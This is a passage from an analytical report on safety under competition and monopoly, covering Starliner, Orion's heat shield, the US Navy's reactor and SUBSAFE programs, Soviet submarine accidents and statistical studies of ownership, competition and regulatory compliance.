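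Much of this evidence comes from 66 interviews, and people who remember a bitter argument may exaggerate how unreasonable the other side was. Isaacman could also criticize his predecessors with little risk to himself, but the investigators had finished their report in November 2025, before he took office. The hands-off approach alone does not explain Starliner's problems, because SpaceX succeeded under the same program.

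Having a second supplier also helped NASA make the cautious choice in the end. It could send Starliner back empty because SpaceX had an already working capsule that could bring the astronauts home. The danger came from trying to get another capsule into service.

The inspector general found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in space. NASA accepted unrealistic schedules and did not use its limited contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator training data. The inspector general also questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing after finding that NASA had authorized some flights too early.

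Starliner's next flight will carry only cargo. It is scheduled for January 2027 (Emily B, 2026, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*). NASA does not expect the capsule to carry astronauts to the station before 2028 (Wall, 2026, *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*), and it plans to retire the station in 2030. Until Starliner carries crews, SpaceX is the only American company taking them there, so NASA depends on a single supplier, which it wanted to avoid. Isaacman still wants two suppliers, but he has said that no crew will fly on Starliner until engineers understand and correct its faults, and that he does not want to keep setting launch dates that NASA cannot meet.

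### Who could call a halt?

After *Columbia*, NASA gave senior engineers and safety officials a line of authority separate from that of its program managers. This was closer to an independent safety authority than anything the shuttle program had, but both lines ended with the administrator, who was also responsible for schedules and costs. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, can criticize NASA publicly and brief Congress, but it cannot stop a launch.

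Declaring a serious mishap is another safeguard because it requires an independent review. NASA did not declare one while Starliner was at the station. In December 2025 panel member Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut, argued that a prompt declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew came home. The inspector general found that NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a mishap, partly because its reporting rules were ambiguous.

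Isaacman said the leadership failures extended up to the administrator at the time. That was Bill Nelson, who as a congressman had flown on the last shuttle mission before the *Challenger* disaster.

By late summer 2026 the panel's chair, Susan Helms, was saying that NASA's new leaders had "basically" turned the culture around by admitting what had gone wrong with Starliner, according to the Ars Technica article *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026). The panel's praise is more credible because it had earlier criticized NASA's handling of the flight. But the praise came only about six months after the admission, which is too soon to tell whether the change will last, since NASA's reforms after *Challenger* took years to fade.

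### Orion's damaged heat shield

Orion flew around the Moon without a crew in late 2022 on the Artemis I mission. Its heat shield had 186 blocks of Avcoat, a resin-based material that chars and wears away as it gets hot. Engineers expected the Avcoat to wear away evenly, but pieces of char broke off in more than 100 places, leaving some holes over an inch deep.

A crew would have survived the damage to Orion's heat shield. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that the layer under the Avcoat reached only 160°F (71°C), well below its 500°F limit. But NASA's models had not predicted the damage. The public learned how serious it was nearly a year and a half after the flight, when the inspector general published close-up photographs in *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (NASA OIG, 2024). The inspector general warned that the same problem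 on a later flight could destroy the capsule or kill its crew.

Hot Avcoat gives off gas, which has to escape through the char. For the Apollo capsules and an Orion test flight in 2014, workers injected Avcoat by hand into a honeycomb, one cell at a time. Marín (2026), in *Artemisa II*, explains that NASA then switched to molded blocks, which were easier to make and inspect but let less gas through.

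Artemis I also used a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again and then comes down. Gas built up inside the blocks and cracked the char. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that the more permeable parts of the same shield did not lose char in the same way, which is good evidence for this explanation.

In December 2024 NASA decided to send four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II with the heat shield already attached to their capsule, but to bring them back on a steeper descent without the skip. This would cut the main period of heating from 14 minutes to eight, giving the gas less time to build up.

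The new path cut the distance Orion could travel after entering the atmosphere by more than 60%, which left fewer ways to avoid bad weather at the landing site.

NASA had considered alternatives that looked safer. It could have kept the crew in Earth orbit, flown around the Moon again without a crew, or used the next capsule, whose heat shield had more permeable Avcoat. Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, told Berger that swapping capsules would have required too many modifications, partly because only the later capsule could dock with another spacecraft. He added, "we're trying to get up hill as quickly as we can."

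### Camarda's dissent

Charles Camarda, the best-known critic of the decision, had spent two decades researching heat protection and flew on the first shuttle mission after the loss of *Columbia*. He thought NASA was relying on a workaround for a shield it knew to be bad. NASA had appointed an independent review team in April 2024, but the public version of the team's report was so heavily redacted that it did little to reassure him or other critics.

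On 8 January 2026, with the launch possibly four weeks away, Isaacman invited Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, to a briefing that lasted more than three hours. Berger and another reporter also attended. NASA's engineers presented data they had never made public, including tests of what would happen if large pieces of the shield came off completely. They had heated the material underneath for up to ten minutes and concluded that the capsule would hold together and the crew would survive.

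Olivas, who had said he would be reluctant to fly on Orion, changed his mind. Camarda did not, though he thanked NASA's leaders for letting him see the data and have his say. In his account, *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda complains that he could not present his own case and that Isaacman began by declaring the decision final. Berger also writes that Isaacman made clear at the outset that he accepted the plan. The briefing was a serious attempt to explain the decision, and more open than anything Thiokol's engineers had in 1986, but Camarda had little chance of changing it.

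### What the safe return proved

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down off San Diego on 10 April. NASA (2026) reported that the first inspections found much less heat shield damage than on Artemis I, with fewer and smaller patches of lost char. In October the agency announced that further analysis had confirmed this, with nine patches counted, compared with 103 on Artemis I. It estimated that cracking and char loss were about a tenth of the Artemis I level. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) notes that tests on samples of the shield were continuing.

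NASA's decision can be read as sound engineering, since it held back the crew for more than three years after Artemis I while it looked for the cause, tested its explanation and prepared for the possibility of being wrong. It can also be read as a gamble that succeeded, since NASA put people on the first flight to use the new path, relying on analysis after its earlier predictions had failed. Before the flight, one outside critic told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed, but put the chance of the shield failing at between one in 50 and one in five.

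The crew's survival is only weak evidence about which side was right, because success was likely on either view, as it was for the shuttle's early flights. Even by the critic's worst estimate, the astronauts had an 80% chance of returning alive.

The condition of the shield is better evidence. NASA's engineers had predicted that the new path would greatly reduce the damage, and it fell from 103 patches to nine. Such a large drop would have been much less likely if they had misunderstood the cause, although less time in the heat might have helped under other explanations too.

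But nobody had this evidence before the launch. The engineers had good reasons to expect the crew to survive, but managers accepted a risk that another uncrewed flight could have reduced, partly because they wanted to move quickly.

NASA is switching to more permeable Avcoat for the Artemis III heat shield, which should also let Orion travel farther before landing. It could have kept the old shield after Artemis II by reasoning as shuttle engineers sometimes did, when they took a flight with little damage as proof that they had solved a problem.

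### China and the 2028 deadline

Politicians have set target dates for Moon landings for years. In 2019 Vice President Mike Pence told NASA to land astronauts by 2024, a deadline it missed. On 18 December 2025, the day Isaacman took office, President Trump signed an executive order setting a new goal of 2028, the last full year of his term. China aims to land its own astronauts by 2030, and Isaacman had told senators earlier that month that if the United States fell behind, it might never catch up. The Moon program therefore now fits the description of a race-driven one.

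It is harder to tell how much China mattered to the heat-shield decision. Behind the Black, an opinion blog, argues that NASA chose to fly the old shield to keep to its schedule and beat China. When Nelson announced the decision in December 2024, he said that a landing in mid-2027 would still come well ahead of China's date. But NASA also postponed Artemis II that day from September 2025 to April 2026, after an earlier delay from 2024. Kshatriya's remark about going as quickly as possible shows that speed mattered, but an official at an agency with a political deadline and no foreign rival might have said the same.

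In March 2026 Isaacman announced plans to speed up the Moon program and build a base there. But NASA has also added an Earth-orbit flight before the first landing. Artemis III, which was to have made that landing, will now stay in Earth orbit in 2027, and landings will begin in 2028 at the earliest. In 1968, by contrast, NASA postponed an Earth-orbit test of its lunar module and sent Apollo 8 to the Moon instead. If Artemis III is delayed by a year, NASA will have very little time to learn from it before the president's deadline.

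## US naval reactors and submarines: a monopoly with a good record

The US Navy's reactor program is strong evidence that a state monopoly can stay careful. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, controls every reactor on American submarines and aircraft carriers. It first sent a reactor to sea in 1955, and no other US office can approve a reactor for a Navy vessel.

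### What the record covers

By December 2024 the fleet had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and 177 million miles, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). More recently, the Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years* gives more than 7,700 reactor-years, and the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) gives more than 179 million miles.

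The program claims that "there has never been a reactor accident, nor any release of radioactivity" that harmed people or the environment. Whether there has been an accident depends on what counts as one, and the wording about releases allows for small ones, which ships still make at sea. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) offers a more precise test. The Department of Energy requires an investigation board whenever an incident exposes someone to 10 rem of radiation or more, twice the yearly federal limit for workers. No incident in the Navy's program has ever reached that threshold. But this test would not count an equipment failure that exposed nobody, however serious it was.

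The claim also leaves out the two American nuclear submarines that have sunk, USS *Thresher* in 1963 and USS *Scorpion* in 1968. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, report that samples from around the wrecks contained low levels of radioactive cobalt from the cooling systems but nothing from the reactor fuel.

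The Navy's 7,700 reactor-years without an accident are not enough on their own to make the case for its methods. With no accidents in that time, the true rate is probably below about one in 2,600 reactor-years, at 95% confidence. The world's nuclear power stations have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five of their reactors have suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would have had about a 15% chance of a clean record through luck. Matching the power stations' rate would still be an achievement for reactors that change power often and must withstand battle.

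### One office from design to disposal

In 1948 the Navy put Captain Hyman Rickover, later an admiral, in charge of its new nuclear power branch. By 1949 he had arranged to run the work for both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled nuclear technology. The program, known as Naval Reactors, still belongs to both the Navy and the commission's successor, the Department of Energy. If one of them presses the program's director to cut corners, he can turn to the other.

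By law, Naval Reactors is responsible for the research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and disposal of the Navy's reactors, and for training the crews. The fleet runs the ships from day to day within limits that Naval Reactors sets. Rickover thought that unless you could point to the one person responsible when something went wrong, "you have never had anyone really responsible". At Chernobyl, by contrast, the designers controlled the important decisions without answering for the outcome.

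The director's term is eight years, much longer than most admirals stay in one post. A director who approves a shortcut is therefore likely to still be in office when it causes trouble. However, Admiral John Richardson left in 2015 after three years.

Each shipyard has a representative who reports to the director rather than to the yard's managers, and at least one assistant checks radiation controls full time. Technicians must stop anyone whose work could lead to a "deficiency", which the program defines as anything that could have been done better. As the yards improved, headquarters widened the definition of a reportable incident to include smaller and smaller mistakes. This is close to the opposite of normalization of deviance. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that, because the definition changed, the number of incidents cannot show whether safety is improving.

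Naval Reactors also routinely asks for minority opinions. Contractors must submit their technical recommendations in writing, after peer review and without steering from headquarters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the Navy did not accept slide presentations as a substitute, though NASA often did. The program records the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to drop one decades later can find out what it was for.

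### What outlived Rickover

Rickover ran the program for more than 33 years, and its success could have been due to him alone. He was famously rude, interviewed officer candidates himself and cultivated allies in Congress, who saved his career when the Navy was about to retire him in 1953. Few organizations could count on finding someone like him, or would want to keep him for so long.

The clean record has lasted about 44 years since Rickover left, longer than he was in charge. On 1 February 1982, just as Rickover retired, President Reagan signed an executive order that set out the office's powers, and Congress later wrote them into law. Some of Rickover's personal habits also became duties of the post. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026), Houston told senators that as director he still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself and had led the sea trials of two new submarines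 in 2025. Rickover also went on such trials. An official who will be aboard when a new submarine first dives has a stronger reason to worry about its reactor than one who stays ashore.

### *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

The Navy's care with reactors did not at first extend to the rest of the submarine. On 10 April 1963, soon after a shipyard overhaul, *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe had probably burst in the engine room and the spray had damaged electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew could not drive the submarine to the surface without the reactor, and ice probably blocked the compressed air that should have emptied the ballast tanks. Some analysts have since argued that an electrical failure came first.

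In either version, the reactor's shutdown helped sink the ship, although the sinking does not count as a reactor accident. The existing procedures had protected the reactor but put the ship at some risk. Naval Reactors afterwards changed them so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

The shipyard had evidence of bad pipework before *Thresher* sailed. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the overhaul, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and 14% were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints would have been substandard. The shipyard was under production pressure even though the Navy had no competitor for this work.

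Two months after the sinking, the Navy created the submarine safety program SUBSAFE, which restricted how deep each submarine could dive and how it could maneuver until inspectors recertified it. SUBSAFE certifies only that a submarine will keep seawater out and can return to the surface if flooding starts. Other programs cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

To certify a submarine, SUBSAFE requires "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that somebody has observed, measured or tested and that somebody else can verify. A welder's good reputation does not count as evidence. If the record for a critical part is missing, the Navy treats the part as uncertified, even if the work was probably sound. The people who want to take the submarine to sea must therefore prove that it is safe.

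Before a submarine leaves the yard after construction or a major overhaul, auditors examine a sample of its records and installed equipment. They also periodically visit the shipyards and contractors to see whether their procedures work. A program manager who wants an exception needs approval from both the engineers responsible for the requirement and the separate organization that verifies compliance.

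The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only *Scorpion*, with 99 men, for reasons that remain unknown. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified. The Navy had put off the full certification work so the submarine could return to sea sooner, and it was sailing under a depth restriction.

The comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's benefit, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. But the Navy lost three submarines in the 18 years after the Second World War, including *Thresher*. At that rate, it would have lost about ten more by now.

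SUBSAFE's paperwork can still be wrong. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. The foundry was the Navy's leading supplier of such castings. No submarine is known to have sunk or flooded as a result, but audits missed the fraud throughout, and it was discovered only when a colleague noticed altered records.

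### A model for NASA

NASA was already studying both Navy programs when it lost *Columbia*, because its head, Sean O'Keefe, had set up an exchange with the Navy. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board then judged the agency against them. Submarines and spacecraft both carry crews into places where a small fault can kill everyone aboard, and the Navy had far fewer accidents.

The Board mainly admired the Navy's separation of powers. In both programs, only the engineers who set the technical requirements could waive them, and those engineers did not work for the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Shuttle managers controlled both the engineering and the safety work, and they could waive requirements more easily. The Board also found SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure.

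The Navy was also better at learning from accidents, including those of other organizations. SUBSAFE training covered the losses of *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, and from 1996 Naval Reactors taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident. NASA had no comparable course on the accident, and its senior managers eventually attended the 143rd session of the Navy's course.

The Board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and has no stake in their cost or schedule. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with these checks, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Some of the difference may be because the Air Force had more proven rockets and more money to spend on each launch.

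### How far the example goes

Naval Reactors had no domestic competitor, but it did have foreign rivals. It developed during the Cold War, and Houston still told senators in 2026 that the program "must outpace adversaries". Rivalry gave the Navy a reason to be careful as well as to hurry, since a submarine with a broken reactor is useless in a war. But the record stayed clean for two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, even though the US Navy had no serious rival at sea in that period. The shuttle program also lost its Soviet rival, but it returned to its old habits.

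Money may explain part of this contrast, because Naval Reactors, unlike the shuttle program, has had loyal support from Congress. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows the department's share of the program's funding rising from $1.95 billion in 2025 to $2.13 billion in 2026, with $2.39 billion requested for 2027. But almost all of the requested increase is for new buildings, and the request would cut operating funds by about 3%.

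An accident would also hurt the Navy more directly than a shuttle accident hurt NASA's sponsors. American nuclear ships visit more than 150 foreign ports, and governments could turn them away after an accident. The crews live beside the reactors and depend on them for air and water. In the earlier calculation of when to launch, this corresponds to a manager who would personally lose a lot in an accident and is therefore much more willing to wait.

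The design of the reactors also helps. Since the late 1950s the Navy has used pressurized water reactors, which tend to stay stable without quick action by the crew, in each new class. It tried a liquid-metal reactor on USS *Seawolf* in 1957 but abandoned the idea. Repeating a familiar design makes safety easier, but it cannot explain why the program had no known accidents in its first years, when Rickover set up a new office and produced a working nuclear submarine in less than seven years.

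Secrecy makes the record hard to check. Naval Reactors sets and enforces its own safety standards, and most of its published figures come from its own reports. GAO, which is outside the program, reviewed its Department of Energy sites for 14 months and endorsed its radiation figures in 1991, but that review is now 35 years old.

The handling of injury claims is a small example of the problem, because the program is judging complaints against itself. In 2023 it stopped adding new veterans' claims to its table of radiation injuries because it considered the awards unscientific. The Department of Veterans Affairs granted 128 such claims in 2025 alone, compared with 73 awards in the program's entire table. The Navy may well be right that the awards are unscientific, since 89% of the lifetime doses were below 1 rem, and Mueller and colleagues disclose the missing claims in a footnote.

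In 2026 the Navy began moving about 70% of the functions and staff out of the command that runs SUBSAFE, partly to deliver ships faster. This may be a larger test. The Navy has not said publicly how the change will affect Naval Reactors.

### The Soviet submarines

The Soviet navy's reactor program was also a state monopoly, but its safety record was much worse. In July 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost cooling water at sea. The submarine had no backup cooling system, so crewmen built one beside the reactor, and eight of them died of radiation within three weeks. In 1968 a liquid-metal-cooled reactor on K-27 failed and killed nine. In August 1985 workers near Vladivostok were lifting the lid off a reactor on K-431 after refueling it. The lid pulled the control rods up with it, and the reactor exploded, killing ten men.

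Reactors had also started up out of control in Soviet shipyards in 1965 and 1970. If the two navies had run their reactors for about the same total time and at the same risk, the chance that all five of these accidents would be Soviet would have been one in 32. The evidence against equal risk is stronger than that, because there were other Soviet accidents. The United States could have kept a minor failure secret, but it would have had trouble hiding an explosion in a port.

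Each navy had the other as a rival and no competitor at home, so the number of competitors cannot explain the difference in their safety records, but their positions in the race might. The Soviet Union was behind and rushed K-19 into service to answer American missile submarines. Stafford and colleagues' model predicts this kind of gamble by a state that is behind but could still catch up. Secrecy within the Soviet program did further damage. The 1965 accident happened while workers were lifting a reactor lid, yet twenty years later the crew refueling K-431 made much the same mistake.

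American wealth and openness don't fully explain the Navy's success either. In January 1961 a small experimental US Army reactor in Idaho exploded after an operator pulled its central control rod too far out by hand, killing all three men on duty. The same government backed the Army's program and Rickover's, and the same Atomic Energy Commission oversaw both, but the design of the Army's reactor let one man cause an explosion by lifting a single rod too far.

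## What statistical studies say about competition, public ownership and safety

State monopolies produced both the US Navy's good reactor record and the Soviet navy's bad one, so individual cases can support almost any view of monopoly. Studies of hundreds or thousands of organizations are a better guide to how often things go wrong.

### What accident histories leave out

Suppose that governments have run 100 dangerous programs, with these invented results:

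| Type of program | Accident | No accident | Total | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontested | 8 | 72 | 80 | 10% |
| Race-driven | 4 | 16 | 20 | 20% |

The race-driven programs had accidents twice as often as the uncontested ones. Two-thirds of the 12 accidents happened in uncontested programs only because there were so many more of those programs. A historian who studied only the accidents might conclude that having a rival makes a program safer, an error called selection bias.

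The same error can exaggerate the importance of whatever investigators find after an accident. Suppose they find schedule pressure in all 12 cases. If 80 of the 88 safe programs were also under pressure, there would be about a one-in-three chance of finding it in all 12 even if pressure made no difference. To find out whether it did, investigators would have to study the safe programs too.

Davies and Probst report in *Regulating Government* that public bodies account for two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the US Clean Water Act. That share means little by itself, because local governments own most American sewage works. Davies and Probst also find that public bodies are more likely than private ones to violate the act, which is more useful because it compares rates.

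The historical cases also make it hard to separate the effects of ownership, competition and regulation. At Chernobyl, the state owned the reactor, nobody else could take over the work, and the state also employed the inspectors. Any of these could have contributed to the accident. The Navy's reactor program has much the same features and a good record, so the combination does not make accidents inevitable, but the comparison cannot show which feature matters most.

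### Do public bodies break the rules more often?

To study ownership, researchers need public and private organizations that do the same job under the same law. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. They used air pollution records from 2000 to 2011 for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals, and drinking-water records from 2010 to 2013 for 4,277 utilities serving at least 10,000 people each. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They adjusted for size, past violations, state, year and local conditions such as poverty.

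| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any air violation in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air violation in a year | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations of drinking-water law | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations of drinking-water law | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
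| Fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a drinking-water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

These differences are small in absolute terms. Only about 5% of the power plants and hospitals had a high-priority violation in a given year, so a 20% increase means roughly one more violator for every 100 facilities.

The result for monitoring violations is the most informative about management. A utility may break a health limit because the river it draws from is polluted, but it commits a monitoring violation when its staff do not take, analyze or report water samples on time. Private water companies, like public ones, are usually local monopolies, so differences in competition probably do not explain the gap.

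The main weakness is that governments did not choose at random which facilities to own. A public hospital may have older buildings, or may have taken on work that no private company wanted. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in an earlier study of water systems that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the detailed results of that study broadly agree with theirs.

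They also argue that the gap in formal action against water utilities is meaningful, though not statistically significant, because their data cover virtually every utility of that size. This coverage does show that regulators took less action against public utilities in those years, but not that ownership was the reason.

### Why a government finds it hard to punish its own agency

A fine hurts a private company's owners, and a company that keeps breaking the law may lose its license to a competitor. A fine on a city's water department takes money from the residents the law is supposed to protect. Regulators can rarely close the department, because nobody else can supply the water. Konisky and Teodoro similarly point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could not realistically threaten to shut down the US Navy.

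Obeying the law can also be harder for public managers. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while public managers have to persuade politicians to raise the money. They therefore have less reason than private managers to comply, and less to fear if they do not.

Public agencies also have political allies who can exempt them from laws. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that generates electricity, wanted to build the Tellico Dam despite two environmental laws. It lost a series of disputes with other agencies and in court, but then Congress gave it an exemption. After the Windscale fire, Britain's Parliament similarly exempted the Atomic Energy Authority's sites from the new licensing law.

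In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation might be incompatible. That would be an argument for private ownership, but David Konisky warned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that privatization can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. Governments could instead give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

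### Nuclear plants after deregulation

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's roughly 100 commercial reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. The safety regulator stayed the same, so researchers can use the sales to study how competition affects safety. The sales are not a test of public ownership, because most of the sellers, like the buyers, were private.

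State regulators had set the old utilities' prices to cover their costs. Benson (2019) explains in *Unbundling the Atom* that such a monopoly earns its profit on its invested capital, not on how efficiently it runs its plants, so it may neglect their operation. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at the rest, which removes the effect of nationwide trends. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier found that output at the sold reactors also rose, by about 10 percentage points. Hausman suggests that better maintenance explains the gains in both safety and output, because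 a company selling at market prices loses a lot of money whenever a reactor stops and so has a reason to prevent breakdowns.

If so, competition gave these owners a reason to be careful, because a power company loses money when an unrepaired fault shuts down its reactor. A program racing to launch a spacecraft, by contrast, falls behind when it stops to fix a fault.

Hausman calls the estimates noisy because unsafe events are rare. In a later replication, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns, and the apparent benefit of the sales became much smaller. When they left out 2008 and 2009, it was no longer statistically significant. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019), but a result that depends on two years is fragile. The evidence that competition did not make the plants much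 less safe is stronger than the evidence that it made them safer.

Competition may do more harm at a plant that is about to close. Hausman thinks the owner of such a plant might skip repairs that would pay off only later. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025) reports that eight of the 13 American reactors shut since 2013 were in competitive markets. Assuming no reactor has changed markets since then, about one in five reactors in competitive markets has closed, compared with one in 14 with regulated prices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not routinely use information about owners' finances to oversee safety. Its officials told GAO that a plant's performance and inspection results are better signs of trouble.

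### Inspection shops and hospitals

Competition more clearly harmed vehicle inspections in New York State, where private garages test cars for excess pollution. The state fixes the price, so a garage cannot attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year, and garages make much of their money from repairs.

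*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, a garage with one more competitor nearby passed about one in 100 of the cars it would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

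Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from the pass rates rather than observing it directly, and areas with many garages may differ in other ways. But two comparisons support their explanation. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. The effect also appeared in cars from model years before 2001, for which the rules made one method of cheating easier, but hardly at all in newer cars.

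The garages were inspectors, however, and the drivers paying them wanted leniency. The study is therefore better evidence about letting an organization choose among competing safety inspectors than about competition between organizations that build dangerous machines. A study of carmakers is more relevant to competition between builders. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports that the study measured emissions on the road and found more cheating where competition was fiercer.

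Studies in England conflict on whether competition for patients makes hospitals safer. *Competition and Quality*, by Burgess, Gossage and Propper, examined the market that the National Health Service introduced in the 1990s and found that competition seemed to go with more deaths after heart attacks. *Death by Market Power*, by Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), examined a 2006 reform using data from 162 hospitals. It found that patients in areas where hospitals could compete more easily were less likely to die and went home sooner, and that their treatment cost no more.

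The price rules may explain the difference. NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* reports that local health agencies bargained with hospitals over both price and quantity before 2006. The reform fixed prices and let patients choose among five hospitals, so hospitals had to attract patients with something other than low prices. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* finds that competition also usually improved performance in earlier research where prices were fixed.

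Fixed prices are not a complete explanation, though. *Ways to Improve Hospital Quality* cites an American study in which competition for Medicare patients, for whom the government sets prices, increased deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia, while competition for patients in private managed-care plans reduced them. But another American study found more deaths among Medicare heart attack patients where hospitals had less competition. Most of the well-designed studies favor competition, including a German study of deaths among stroke patients at 947 hospitals, which *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* summarizes.

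New York also fixed the price of its vehicle tests, with the opposite result. Competition seems to give customers more of what they want and can recognize, so it helps safety only if they are the people at risk and can tell a safe provider from a dangerous one.

### The effect of the regulator

Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. In public hearings that began in 1972 on emergency cooling systems, critics accused it of hiding its own engineers' doubts and intimidating staff who disagreed. Congress then gave the regulatory work to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

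Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, examined whether tougher scrutiny made reactors safer. After adjusting for technical features, age and other conditions, he found that a 1% longer operating-license review was associated with 0.4% fewer low-level safety incidents each month. If that relationship held for larger changes, a review twice as long would be associated with about 24% fewer incidents.

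Benson acknowledges that this does not prove longer reviews caused the improvement. Reviews had started to lengthen before the Commission was split up, so the result is stronger evidence about the intensity of scrutiny than about having a separate regulator. Inspectors' experience may also matter. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that doubling it raised nuclear plant staff's emergency training scores by only 0.3 percentage points.

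The regulator can also change the effect of competition. Hausman thinks her result depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, because the threat of closure makes carelessness expensive. New York's garages faced a weaker threat. The state audited all of them in 2010 but suspended or revoked the licenses of fewer than 2%.

### From small violations to catastrophes

Catastrophes are too rare for any of these studies to measure how competition or ownership affects them. At the world's rate of about one severe core accident per 4,000 reactor-years, 50 reactors running for ten years would have an 88% chance of avoiding one. If selling the reactors had doubled the risk, the chance would still be 78%, so ten years without an accident could not show whether the risk had doubled.

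Researchers therefore count minor events and assume that the same habits lead to major ones. The assumption is reasonable for the missed water tests, since a utility that does not test its water may also miss the first signs of serious contamination. It is less reliable for emergency shutdowns, which are often a sign of a fault but also mean that the safety system has worked. An owner who loses money with each shutdown can reduce the count by fixing more faults or by letting the reactor run closer to its limits.

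Routine measures may also fail to separate good plants from bad ones. According to GAO, 91 of the 94 American reactors were in the regulator's best category in June 2025.

A company also has different reasons to prevent small and large accidents. It pays for a small one itself, in repairs and lost sales, but a catastrophe can do far more damage than the company could pay for, and American law limits how much a reactor's owner owes for one. Competition could therefore make a company better at preventing everyday faults without giving it enough reason to prevent a catastrophe.

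Governments' reluctance to punish their own agencies probably extends to catastrophic risks, although the statistical evidence for this reluctance is weaker than the evidence that public bodies break more rules. Governments are reluctant because the public pays the fine, the agency has political allies and nobody else can do its work. These obstacles are all likely to be greater for a large national program than for a town's water supply.

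## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases involved different rivals and technologies, but in most of them the people responsible for the schedule also decided whether to stop.

| Case | Rival | Source of hurry | Who could stop work on safety grounds | Hazard known beforehand? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Germany, until its defeat | War with Japan; Potsdam conference | The project's own leaders | Yes | Air did not ignite; fallout reached ranches; two scientists died after the war |
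| Windscale | None | Hydrogen bomb deadline; possible test ban | The Atomic Energy Authority's own managers | Partly | Reactor fire, 1957 |
| Moon programs | Each other | The race; Kennedy's deadline; Soviet anniversaries | Program leaders | Partly for Apollo 1; many faults in Soyuz 1, but not the parachute | Four crew members died in 1967; Americans landed in 1969 |
| Soviet nuclear power | None | Output targets; demand for electricity | The ministries and their station managers | Yes | Chernobyl explosion, 1986 |
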